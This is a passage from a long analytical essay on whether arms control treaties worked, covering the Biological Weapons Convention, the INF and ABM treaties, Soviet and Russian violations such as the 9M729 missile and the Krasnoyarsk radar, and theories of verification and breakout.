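Iraq, often cited as the convention's other great violator, is a less clear case because it made its weapons before ratifying. It signed in 1972 but did not ratify until 1991, after the Gulf War. According to Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Iraq tried to develop biological weapons from 1974 to 1978, gave up because it had made too little progress, and began again in 1985. The second programme's staff of about 100 filled some 200 bombs and 25 missile warheads around the time of the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, a stockpile that Poor Toulabi considers barely significant.

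Most of Iraq's programme did not breach the convention, because Iraq had signed but not yet ratified it. Its conduct was still hardly innocent, since a signatory is not supposed to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying. After ratifying, Iraq hid the evidence until inspectors forced it to admit that it had produced and weaponised biological agents.

South Africa is a clearer case. It had been a party to the convention since 1975 when it started a biological weapons programme in 1981. The programme was small and was meant mainly for assassination and sabotage. Its two main laboratories, which also did chemical work, had about 160 technical employees, only a few of whom knew about the offensive work. The outgoing white government closed the programme in 1993, partly so that its successors would not inherit it.

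### What was left for the treaty to add

The United States had by far the largest programme outside the Soviet Union, and it renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. Britain had given up its own programme in the 1950s, France in 1967 and Canada in 1969. The main Western powers had therefore given up biological weapons before the convention banned them. Poor Toulabi, who traced each programme's history, concludes that the convention's adoption did not directly lead any state to abandon biological weapons.

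This looks like a textbook selection effect. One reason to give the convention slightly more credit is that governments may have changed course early because they expected a treaty. Britain proposed a draft in July 1969, four months before the American decision, and Poor Toulabi finds that the prospect of a global ban, along with public opinion, played a part in that decision. But the main strategic reason was that Washington thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter an enemy. The prospect of a treaty may have brought the decision forward, but it probably didn't determine it.

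The convention may also have kept the United States from returning to biological weapons. In the 1980s Washington strongly suspected that Moscow was cheating, and it could have reversed its renunciation of these weapons if that had been only an announced policy. It rearmed with chemical weapons, whose possession no treaty yet prohibited, but not with biological ones.

That contrast is some of the better evidence that the convention restrained a state that obeyed it, but it is only one case and there are other explanations. Chemical weapons act quickly and armies had used them in battle, while biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so American generals might not have pursued them even without a treaty. But a generation earlier they had thought the weapons worth a programme of 3,400 people, so the legal ban probably made at least some difference to how seriously anyone considered returning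 to them.

### Did fewer states try?

To estimate what other states would have done without the convention, we need to know how many tried to build biological weapons and when. Both are uncertain, but counting every state that had, probably had or possibly had a programme gives 23 over the past century. The number of active programmes rose from none in 1920 to possibly eight in 1990, fifteen years after the convention took effect. *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) describes most of these programmes as small, with only crude means of spreading disease.

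Poor Toulabi is more sceptical of the accusations. He found that many came from a single American government statement that later authors repeated until it looked like established fact. Libya, for example, had been under suspicion for years, but British and American experts who inspected the country after 2003 found that it had never had a biological programme. He counts only 11 states that pursued or possessed biological weapons between 1946 and 2010, with China's status unclear. An earlier dataset by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang lists 16 states that pursued them at some point and 11 that possessed them.

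By Poor Toulabi's dates, seven programmes were active in the mid-1960s, four just after the United States had destroyed its stocks, six in the late 1980s and four in 2010. The number fell before 1972 because of the Western powers' own decisions, and rose afterwards because of Iraq and South Africa. These counts don't suggest that the convention reduced the number of programmes. But interest in biological weapons might have grown much faster without it, so the counts alone can't show whether it restrained anyone.

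Chemical weapons provide a comparison. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of both chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments agreed to ban possession of biological weapons in 1972 and of chemical weapons only in 1993. If the biological convention discouraged new programmes, new biological programmes should have become rarer relative to new chemical ones between those years. The table uses Poor Toulabi's starting dates.

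| Programmes started | 1946 to 1971 | 1972 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 4 (Israel, France, Egypt, North Korea) | 4 (Iraq twice, Rhodesia, South Africa) |
| Chemical | 4 (Israel, Egypt, North Korea, Iraq) | 7 (Chile, Rhodesia, Yugoslavia, Syria, South Africa, Libya, Iran) |

The table leaves out states that only stepped down from having chemical weapons to researching them, and four whose chemical programmes Poor Toulabi couldn't date. Chemical and biological programmes were equally common at first, but then only chemical programmes became more common. If biological programmes had spread as chemical ones did, there would have been seven new ones after 1972 instead of four, so on this estimate the convention prevented about three.

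That estimate is fragile, because one more secret programme would reduce it by a third. Chemical weapons were also especially attractive in the 1980s because Iraq was using them against Iran. Poor Toulabi finds that having a rival with chemical weapons was enough to explain eight of the fourteen cases in which a state began to pursue them. The estimate could also be too high if some governments chose chemical weapons because biological ones were illegal. Still, the comparison suggests that governments were becoming more interested in unconventional weapons in these years and that something held biological programmes back. That could plausibly have been the convention or the difficulty of making biological weapons work.

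Poor Toulabi ran a statistical model on data from 1945 to 2000 and found that, in any given year, a member of the convention was about a fifth as likely as a comparable non-member to begin pursuing biological weapons. Horowitz and Narang used the same model with their own list of programmes, and in their published results membership made almost no difference. The results differ because Poor Toulabi removed nine countries from the list for lack of evidence, most of them members of the convention, including Bulgaria, Cuba, Iran and Vietnam. Whether membership seems to have restrained countries therefore depends on whether one believes the American accusations.

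Even if Poor Toulabi's list is right, a selection effect could explain much of the result. The model may also partly reflect a difference between two periods, because nobody could join before 1972 and all earlier programmes therefore count as the work of non-members. Many states also had other reasons to do without biological weapons. In the same model, having an ally with nuclear weapons reduced the risk by more than half.

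Of the four biological weapons programmes that began between 1972 and 1992, only South Africa's belonged to a party to the convention. Iraq had not ratified it, and Rhodesia, whose white minority government other states refused to recognise, was outside it. Poor Toulabi thinks that Israel still had biological weapons in 2010 and that Egypt was still pursuing them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, Israel has not signed the convention and Egypt has signed without ratifying. Governments that wanted these weapons seem to have taken the legal commitment seriously enough to avoid it. This is what we would expect if the convention screened out states that wanted the weapons, and it means that membership was some evidence of a government's intentions.

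### Did the convention make matters worse?

A harsher criticism is that the convention did harm. The Soviet Union massively expanded its biological weapons programme just as the United States gave up its own, and the treaty gave the Soviet programme cover. The convention may have made the most dangerous programme in the world larger.

The order of events counts against the simplest version of this argument, because the decree that launched the modern programme came in 1971, before any state had signed the convention. The programme also had causes that did not depend on the treaty. According to Smithson, Soviet military leaders had been losing interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s as their nuclear forces grew. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who was well connected in the Kremlin, persuaded the leadership that new biotechnology could make the weapons far more useful. He and his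 colleagues also wanted military money to rebuild Soviet biology. Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support, had crippled the field for decades.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that Soviet leaders saw a treaty as a way to make the American renunciation permanent and leave themselves with a monopoly. Moscow had at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and it changed its position in 1971, the same year as the decree. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, reportedly regarded the weapons as a surprise advantage that cost "pennies on the dollar" compared with other weapons, and such an advantage is worth more if the other side has promised not to match it. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who later defected, described his government's approach to the convention as plain deception.

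But the United States had already disarmed unilaterally, so most of this opportunity would have existed without the convention. The treaty would have made cheating more attractive only to the extent that it made the United States less likely to resume its own program. Critics who argue that the convention encouraged Moscow in this way must therefore accept that it also restrained Washington.

Many people in the Soviet programme believed, or at least heard, that the Americans were cheating too. Officials told scientists at the military institutes that the United States had a secret programme and that their job was to defend the motherland. At Biopreparat, the KGB occasionally made the same claim in briefings, without evidence. Lev Zaikov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, repeated it in a 1990 memorandum to Gorbachev.

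The United States may have helped to create the Soviet belief that it was secretly keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. From about 1965 to mid-1971, American agencies used double agents to feed Moscow false information about American biological weapons work. At first they wanted to mislead Soviet scientists about which biological agents the Americans had chosen. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the operation continued, now spreading the false claim that the offensive programme had secretly survived. It ended when an official who had learned of it alerted the National Security Council.

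The evidence that the false information caused the Soviet breach is weak. It doesn't appear in the available Politburo papers or in the surviving accounts of the scientists' 1971 proposal and the decision that followed, and no former insider has recalled hearing of it. The claim that the Americans were cheating was also convenient for officials who wanted money and for managers who needed scientists to do unpleasant work. Some people surely believed the claim, but that doesn't show that it caused the programme.

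If the deception did matter, it is to blame rather than the convention, which did not yet exist when the operation ended. The convention could be faulted for giving neither side a way to correct a false belief. The United States invited Soviet officials to see its former weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick, but they were dismissive, and a visit to one building would prove little to anyone who suspected that the work had moved elsewhere.

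The Soviet programme would probably have been about as large without the convention. It might have been somewhat smaller if Soviet leaders had worried that the United States was free to resume its own programme, or larger if the army had been able to build and train openly, but there is no strong evidence for either.

### Stigma and the right to complain

Defenders of the convention mainly argue that it changed what governments consider acceptable. Lele (2025), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, credits it with building a global consensus against turning biology into a weapon. The convention had 189 parties by May 2025.

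No state now says it has biological weapons or claims a right to them. But in 1938 the Soviet defence minister said publicly that the Red Army was "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons against an aggressor that used them first, and in the 1960s the United States published a good deal about its work on them. States with nuclear weapons still usually announce them. Poor Toulabi thinks that biological weapons bring their owners no prestige, and that even the states that had them treated them as a shameful secret.

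The Soviet case shows that a state can hide a weapons program without restraining it. But a weapon that a government must hide cannot easily deter anyone, and its army can't train with it openly, so a state that wants a deterrent or a symbol of power has less reason to choose it. This is a good reason to think that the norm reduced demand for biological weapons, especially among weaker states. The argument rests on incentives, however, and nobody has produced cabinet papers in which a government rejects biological weapons because of the convention.

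Some of the credit for restraint also belongs to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had already stigmatised the weapons. In the 1960s, Canadian officials were already worrying about what would happen if the public learned of their research. The lack of biological warfare since 1972 is even weaker evidence that the convention worked, because there was very little between 1945 and 1972 either. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* calls the protocol a "qualified success" at best, and suggests that deterrence, technical limits and the weapons' defects may explain why nobody has used them on a large scale.

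The convention's use as a legal argument is better documented. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could tell Moscow that it was breaking a treaty it had helped to write. Without the convention, they would have been protesting a legal program. The first foreign visits followed in 1991, and the Russian confession in 1992. The convention also gave Soviet diplomats a reason to oppose their own weapons establishment, and Karpov's reply to Alibekov suggests that some of them welcomed it.

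The same story shows how little the legal argument could do alone. Washington barely used it for a decade after Sverdlovsk because it lacked proof. When the proof came, the two governments kept the matter quiet to avoid weakening Gorbachev, and later Yeltsin. They might also have got some of the same results without a treaty. In 1989, years before there was a chemical weapons convention, Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange information on their chemical stockpiles. Moscow had a reason to hide its biological weapons because they were illegal, but the prospect of inspection made hiding them difficult. The Politburo's plans to destroy the biological stockpile came before the defections, when it was expecting chemical inspectors.

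### Separate verdicts

The convention did not detectably restrain the Soviet Union before 1986. Full compliance would have meant having no biological weapons staff, but the Soviet programme had about 65,000. If the programme would have been about the same size without the convention, the effectiveness score for those years is about zero, or possibly slightly negative. After 1989, the convention, the chemical weapons talks and the collapse of the Soviet state all helped to expose and shrink the programme. Nobody outside Russia can say how complete the disclosure and cuts were.

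The United States, Britain, Canada and France, which complied with the convention, had already given up their biological weapons by 1972, so it could affect them only by keeping them from taking those weapons up again. It seems likely to have had a real but modest effect of this kind on the United States. Complying left the four states without biological weapons while Moscow had a great many. Such a gap matters more with pathogens than with ships because one hidden stockpile could kill on an enormous scale. But the American renunciation had already exposed them to that danger, and they had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

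The convention probably kept some states from starting biological weapons programmes, but the evidence is statistical and thin. A reasonable estimate is that it had prevented between zero and about four programmes by 1992, and the comparison with chemical weapons suggests three. These would probably have been small, like those of Iraq and South Africa. Poor Toulabi finds no new programme after Iraq's second attempt in 1985, although his data stop in 2010 and he could have missed a well-hidden one.

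Only a handful of the convention's 189 parties are known to have broken it, so it looks fairly successful if we count governments. But the number of people working on the weapons makes its first seventeen years look terrible. Three programmes the size of Iraq's would have employed about 300 people, less than 0.5% of the Soviet programme's workforce.

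## What did the missile treaties change before they collapsed?

Missiles are easier to count than biological weapons because satellites can photograph launchers and several treaties required Washington and Moscow to tell each other what they held. Estimates of what they would have built without the treaties therefore start from more reliable numbers. Moscow violated the two best-known missile treaties in different ways. Russia deployed a missile banned by the INF Treaty, and the Soviet Union built a radar of a kind the ABM Treaty permitted, but in a prohibited location.

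### The 2,692 missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most NATO countries but not the United States. This alarmed Europeans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, because they doubted that an American president would strike the Soviet Union on their behalf if Soviet missiles could then destroy American cities. In December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 new American missiles in five European countries (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles) while the United States tried to negotiate limits. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the first of these missiles arrived in late 1983, and returned in March 1985.

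The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles of certain ranges. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. The Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which together could carry 1,962 warheads. Both sides also had to destroy the launchers, but they could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other weapons.

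The INF Treaty's inspectors visited missile bases, storage depots and repair plants, sometimes at short notice, and each side could station monitors permanently outside one of the other's assembly plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts this among the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control and finds that none of them had a known major failure. That is a little generous to the INF inspections, because they ended in May 2001 and American intelligence found Russia's banned missile years later by other means.

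### Would they have gone anyway?

The total of 2,692 overstates what the treaty achieved because it includes old Soviet missiles that the SS-20 was already replacing and several hundred American Pershing I missiles that were in storage. A better starting point is 1,226, the sum of the 654 SS-20s and the 572 missiles NATO had planned.

Even without the INF Treaty, NATO might not have deployed all 572 missiles it planned. Nearly 3 million people protested across Europe in October 1983. The Dutch government delayed its share of the missiles from 1986 to 1988 and would accept them only if the Soviet Union deployed more SS-20s. But all five host governments had agreed to the plan, and deployment was well under way by 1987.

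The thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev is a bigger problem for the estimate, because it might have led to the removal of many missiles even without a treaty. Russia's non-strategic nuclear warheads, which are for shorter-range weapons, offer a comparison because no treaty has ever limited their number. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that American estimates of that number fell from between 2,000 and 4,000 about fifteen years ago to between 1,000 and 2,000, the lowest since the 1950s. Moscow evidently gave up many of these warheads without a treaty requiring it to.

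Soviet generals, however, did not want to give up the SS-20. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), quotes the Soviet diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that the military regarded many of Gorbachev's compromises as one-sided. Dobrynin considered the SS-20s in Asia part of Soviet defences against China and American bases. Even Gorbachev's offer of October 1986 would have left 33 SS-20s in Asia and let the United States keep 100 missiles on its territory.

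If that offer is the low baseline and the full 1,226 the high one, the treaty removed between about 130 and 1,200 modern missiles. The upper half of that range seems more likely for the first few years, since the missiles were new and neither side had shown any sign of scrapping them unilaterally. It seems less likely after the Soviet Union broke up. Before the breach, compliance was perfect and the treaty probably had a large effect, which shrank as the Cold War receded.

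### Missiles at sea and in the air

The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and it left every European city within reach of Soviet weapons. When the Senate debated it in 1988, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci admitted that Moscow could retarget its long-range missiles at Europe "with some disruption to their programming". Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, agreed that other missiles and aircraft could take over the SS-20's missions.

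Russia later developed new substitutes for the banned missiles. In October 2015 its ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles more than 1,500 kilometres at targets in Syria, which was legal because the missiles were launched from the sea. Russia also developed the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile. The United States already had sea-launched Tomahawk cruise missiles.

These weapons were imperfect replacements. The Jerusalem Post explains that the treaty singled out ground launchers because they are easier to hide than the ships and aircraft that other militaries track. The treaty removed a class of hard-to-find weapons from Europe but did not make Europe much harder to attack, so its benefit was narrower than the number of destroyed missiles suggests.

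China was free to build missiles that the treaty forbade to Russia and the United States. In 2007 the Russian minister Sergei Ivanov complained to his American counterpart that theirs were the only two countries that couldn't deploy such missiles, and said that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia, with American support, proposed opening the treaty to all countries, but no others joined. By 2014 another Russian official counted almost 30 countries with missiles of this kind. Because the treaty didn't restrain these countries, their missiles gave both Russia and the United States a reason to regret it.

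### The missile that Russia called legal

The Congressional Research Service gives these dates for the dispute over the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile in secret |
| 2008 | Flight tests begin |
| May 2013 | The United States raises its concerns with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
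| December 2016 | Russia apparently begins to deploy the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States names the 9M729, and Russia admits that it exists but calls it legal |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| 4 December 2018 | The United States declares a material breach |
| 2 February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty, and the United States gives six months' notice |
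| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

The United States took six years after the first tests to accuse Russia publicly, partly because the treaty's exemptions helped Russia hide the violation. The treaty allowed parties to test missiles for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. According to Daniel Coats, then the director of American national intelligence, Russia fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

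Russia replied that the 9M729 had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. It also accused the United States of three violations, which concerned armed drones, target missiles used to test defences, and the launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania, which Russia said could fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three charges. The charge about the launchers looks stronger in hindsight, because the American army's Typhon system can now fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from the ground using a variant of the same launcher (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). This doesn't prove that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that nobody could convert the Romanian launchers. The United States refused, arguing that looking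 at a missile would not show how far it could fly.

The war in Ukraine has largely settled the question of range. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cited a military source who said a 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025. That claim came from one side in the war, but Balmforth (2026), in *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, reported that two experts who studied photographs of the debris thought they strongly indicated the same missile. Russia could have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended, but the simpler explanation is that the American accusation was right.

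By December 2018, according to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia had four battalions with nearly 100 of the missiles. Full compliance would have meant none. Jim Mattis told senators in 2017, before he became defence secretary, that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". The table compares Russia's actual total with three guesses at what both countries would have had in 2018 without the treaty.

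| Missiles in 2018 without the treaty | Missiles avoided despite the breach | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,226 (all the modern missiles of the 1980s) | about 1,130 | 0.92 |
| 613 (half of them) | about 510 | 0.84 |
| 133 (Gorbachev's offer of 1986) | about 30 | 0.25 |

All three scores are positive, but they hide an imbalance, since Russia had all the remaining missiles and the United States had none.

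### Deployments since 2019

Events since the treaty ended help us choose between these baselines. If the treaty had still been holding back hundreds of missiles in 2018, we would expect both countries to have started building them soon after it lapsed.

Russia's known additions have been small. It may have formed a fifth 9M729 battalion since 2018, but nobody has confirmed this publicly. In November 2024 it fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) puts the missile's range at about 3,500 kilometres. Vladimir Putin announced in August 2025 that the first Oreshniks had entered service (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Russia used the missile again in January 2026 and, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*, most recently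 in May. In December 2025, Lewis and two colleagues identified a likely base in Belarus. By September 2026, Ukraine's intelligence chief was saying that units of the Oreshnik brigade were in the country, according to *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026). Estimates in the Odessa Journal from May 2026 give Russia 10 to 12 Oreshniks and at least 16 launchers for the 9M729, the same number that Kristensen and colleagues attribute to the four battalions of 2018.

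The United States has mostly sent its new launchers abroad for exercises. Its navy took one that can hold Tomahawks to the Danish island of Bornholm in September 2023. The army took its Typhon launcher to the Philippines in 2024, Australia in July 2025 and Japan that September. Its new hypersonic missile also went to Australia in July 2025, on its first trip abroad. In July 2024 the Biden administration had promised to station the Typhon temporarily in Germany, but the Trump administration effectively shelved that plan in May 2026, according to Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* (2026). Germany then decided to buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers, as Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reported in July. The first may not arrive until 2031, according to Großwald's *Pistorius and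 Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

American deployments are good evidence that the treaty restrained the United States. The cruise missiles the United States based in Europe from 1983, and destroyed under the treaty, were a land-based version of the Tomahawk. It kept Tomahawks at sea for decades afterwards, along with a naval launcher that engineers could adapt for land use, but it did not field them on land again until the treaty ended.

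The evidence that the treaty restrained Russia is weaker. The American government believes that Russia based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, a missile it flew four times between 2011 and 2013. One test covered about 5,800 kilometres, which exceeded the treaty's upper limit, and two others covered only about 2,050. The longer flight arguably allowed Russia to develop such a missile legally while the treaty was in force. A CSIS profile cites a March 2018 report by the Russian news agency TASS that a different weapon had replaced the RS-26 in the country's armament plan. Competing priorities may therefore have delayed the missile more than the treaty did.

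The war in Ukraine makes all this harder to interpret. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, two and a half years after the treaty ended. In that time, neither Russia nor the United States is publicly known to have fielded a new type of intermediate-range land missile. The treaty may no longer have been restraining them much, or the weapons may have taken longer to develop. Since 2022, the war has given Russia a reason to want these missiles and a use for every one it makes, so it could have made Russia's stockpile larger or smaller. The war has also increased Germany's interest in Tomahawks.

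The invasion also led Washington to leave talks that might have produced new limits. Putin had promised in 2019 not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO dismissed the promise because the 9M729 was already in place, but in January 2022 Washington said it was willing to discuss restrictions. Russia dropped its promise in August 2025. But even if the treaty had lasted until 2022, it might not have survived the war, in which Russia has used two kinds of missile that the treaty would have banned.

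The American deployments in Asia are easier to separate from Ukraine because they have more to do with China's missiles, which Trump had given as a reason for leaving the treaty. But China's arsenal is itself another cause, since it would have worried Washington with or without the treaty.

Seven years after the collapse, the known increase is tens of missiles, not hundreds. The large rise in Russian non-strategic warheads that American commanders predicted in 2020 hasn't happened either. This makes the lowest baseline in the table the most plausible for 2018. By the end, the treaty was probably preventing far fewer missiles than it had in 1991 and restraining the United States more than Russia.

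### A limit on defences

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences to make attack less tempting. A country that cannot protect itself from retaliation has a strong reason not to strike first. If neither side has defences, neither needs extra missiles to overcome them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) gives the limits as 200 interceptors per side across two sites, which the parties cut to 100 at one site in 1974. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could also guide interceptors.

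Both governments were already losing enthusiasm for missile defence. The Soviet Union had planned 128 interceptors around Moscow, but construction slowed in 1968 and only 64 were ready by 1970. In 1969 President Nixon proposed up to twelve American sites. The United States finished only one, in North Dakota in 1975, and shut it down within months even though the treaty allowed it. The interceptors were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them by adding warheads. The treaty may therefore have prevented almost no interceptors if both sides would have given up anyway, or several hundred if each would have kept building because the other did.

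The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty's effect on offensive weapons is hard to measure. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Worst Ever Treaty Provisions* (2012), credits it with braking "one source of nuclear weapon requirements" for three decades, and blames the separate SALT agreement for failing to stop missiles with several warheads. The strategist Thomas Schelling, who had approved of the 1972 agreements, complained in 1985 that later talks had argued over numbers and ignored the race in technology. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, notes that this race continued throughout the 1970s and 1980s. The number of warheads grew despite the treaty, but it might have grown faster if each side had also faced expanding missile defenses.

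### What the Krasnoyarsk radar was for

American intelligence found the radar in 1983, hundreds of miles inside the Soviet Union and pointing north-east across Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that it could serve as the "battle manager" of a nationwide missile defence. A January 1984 White House study accused Moscow of five violations of arms agreements and of "almost certainly" or "probably" committing four more, according to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, a press article in the CIA's files. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* concluded from this and other activity that Moscow had decided to subvert the ABM Treaty soon after signing it.

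The Federation of American Scientists replied that the strategic effect would be "not much" even if every charge were true. The United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that were almost impossible to find, and the Soviet Union had one huge, vulnerable radar.

Later evidence supports the federation's view of the radar's importance and the critics' view that it was illegal. An internal Soviet note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, describes the antenna as covering the north-eastern direction of missile attack, which is the job of an early-warning radar. The CIA's record for *THE KRASNOYARSK RADAR* (1986) lists a May 1986 paper with a subtitle about closing the final gap in missile coverage, so some American analysts may already have reached the same view. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described the station as identical to half a dozen others in permitted places.

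The Soviets built the station at an illegal site to save money. Two former Soviet officials, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, later explained that a legal site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland and used space tracking as the cover story. Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted the station's real purpose to his American counterpart in September 1989 and promised to dismantle it. The next month he publicly compared its size to that of the Egyptian pyramids.

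The radar did not change the military balance, because it never worked. Americans who toured it in 1987 found empty shells, and the Soviet Union halted construction that October. A finished radar would have given Moscow only the warning it could have obtained legally by spending more. The treaty's central limit on interceptors held completely during this breach.

The political damage was greater. Even prominent supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, condemned the radar. In July 1988, Powell told Ronald Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that his advisers were split over whether to declare a material breach. Opponents argued that the United States should declare one only if it was ready to leave the treaty or commit a comparable violation, and it was ready for neither. Later that month, Moscow offered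 to dismantle the radar without repeating its demand that the United States give up radars in Greenland and England, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

The Soviet Union gave way because it wanted to keep the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* reported that the Soviets hoped the treaty would slow American research on space-based defences, which Reagan had launched in 1983, and Gorbachev also wanted a new agreement on long-range missiles. Russia had much less to lose in 2019. Krepon suspects that its generals had always wanted to recover the missiles Gorbachev gave away, though he admits this is speculation.

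### Missile defence after 2002

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 and had installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California by 2017. The treaty would have banned them because they are at sites it didn't permit and defend the whole country, but they number fewer than the 100 it allowed at one site. Kristensen and colleagues count 68 interceptors around Moscow in 2026, also below the old limit, and see no sign that their planned replacement has entered service. These counts exclude each country's interceptors for shorter-range missiles.

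Cost and technical difficulty seem to have been bigger obstacles to a full national shield than the treaty was. If the treaty had been the main obstacle, both countries would probably have built far more in the two decades after it ended. This is weaker evidence about 1972, because the rivalry was fiercer then and the later American aim was a limited defence against countries such as North Korea.

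The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty may have had more effect on offensive weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia's nuclear modernisation is partly a response to American missile defence, which Russian leaders have long seen as a threat to their ability to retaliate. In 2007 Putin threatened to leave the INF Treaty so that he could aim missiles at the defence sites the United States was planning in Poland and the Czech Republic. The ABM Treaty would have prohibited those sites, so its end may have helped to bring down the INF Treaty. It can't have been the only cause, since Ivanov blamed missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China that same year, and Russia had probably already begun work on the 9M729.

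## When does cheating cancel the benefit of an agreement?

Russia's illegal cruise missiles and Japan's overweight cruisers were few compared with the weapons that the agreements had removed or prevented. But the size of a breach alone is a poor guide to how much it matters. Fifty hidden tanks would hardly matter to a country that faces 5,000 of them, while one hidden stock of a contagious germ might matter a great deal.

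### Detection in time to respond

The usual test comes from Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when the INF talks opened in 1981. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes him as calling verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator the benefit. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change the balance of power before the other side can respond.

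Nitze applied the test to the INF Treaty in a December 1987 speech, which appears in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory. But he thought it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and that without testing, training and maintenance the missiles would not amount to a significant force.

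Cheating cancels the benefit of an agreement when it produces a real advantage before the rival can discover it and respond. Suppose a state secretly builds 20 missiles a year and needs 100 extra missiles to gain a real advantage, which would take five years. If its rival needs two years to build a response, the rival must discover the cheating within three years, when there are 60 illegal missiles. Discovery after four years would give the cheating state a year's advantage.

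A cheat can shorten the five years by preparing for breakout, a rapid move from the permitted level to a forbidden capability. Allan Krass, who studied verification in the 1980s, thought that a secret breakout works only if the new capability is substantial and stays hidden until the cheat is ready to use it. Deep cuts in the permitted forces can lengthen the time a breakout takes. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, Bunn (1990) expected that after the planned cuts in conventional forces in Europe, NATO would have months rather than days of warning if the Soviet Union rebuilt its army.

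In testimony on SALT II, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, argued that cheats faced a "double bind" because a breach small enough to stay hidden would be too small to matter, and the United States would discover any larger one in time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute quotes him in its 1985 study *The politics of verification*. *Verifying START* similarly argues that even a few hundred illegal warheads on mobile missiles would need so many support facilities that the United States would surely notice them.

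Detecting a violation is useful only if somebody acts on it. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987) quotes the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 warning that the victim's reaction deters a cheat, and that democracies might find it hard to react. Britain's behaviour in 1936 supports him. The German section of British naval intelligence doubted that the Bismarck was within the limit, but the director of naval intelligence and the navy's director of plans, who had helped to negotiate the agreement with Germany, insisted that she was. When British inspectors found that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was overweight, the government considered protesting but decided not to, because it wanted better relations with Italy and an Italian signature on the new naval treaty.

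### The case against tolerating small breaches

President Reagan held that no breach was too small to matter. In February 1985, he told Congress that strict compliance with every provision was fundamental and that his administration would "not accept anything less" (Reagan Library, 1985). The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* repeats this and calls past compliance "an essential prerequisite" for further agreements.

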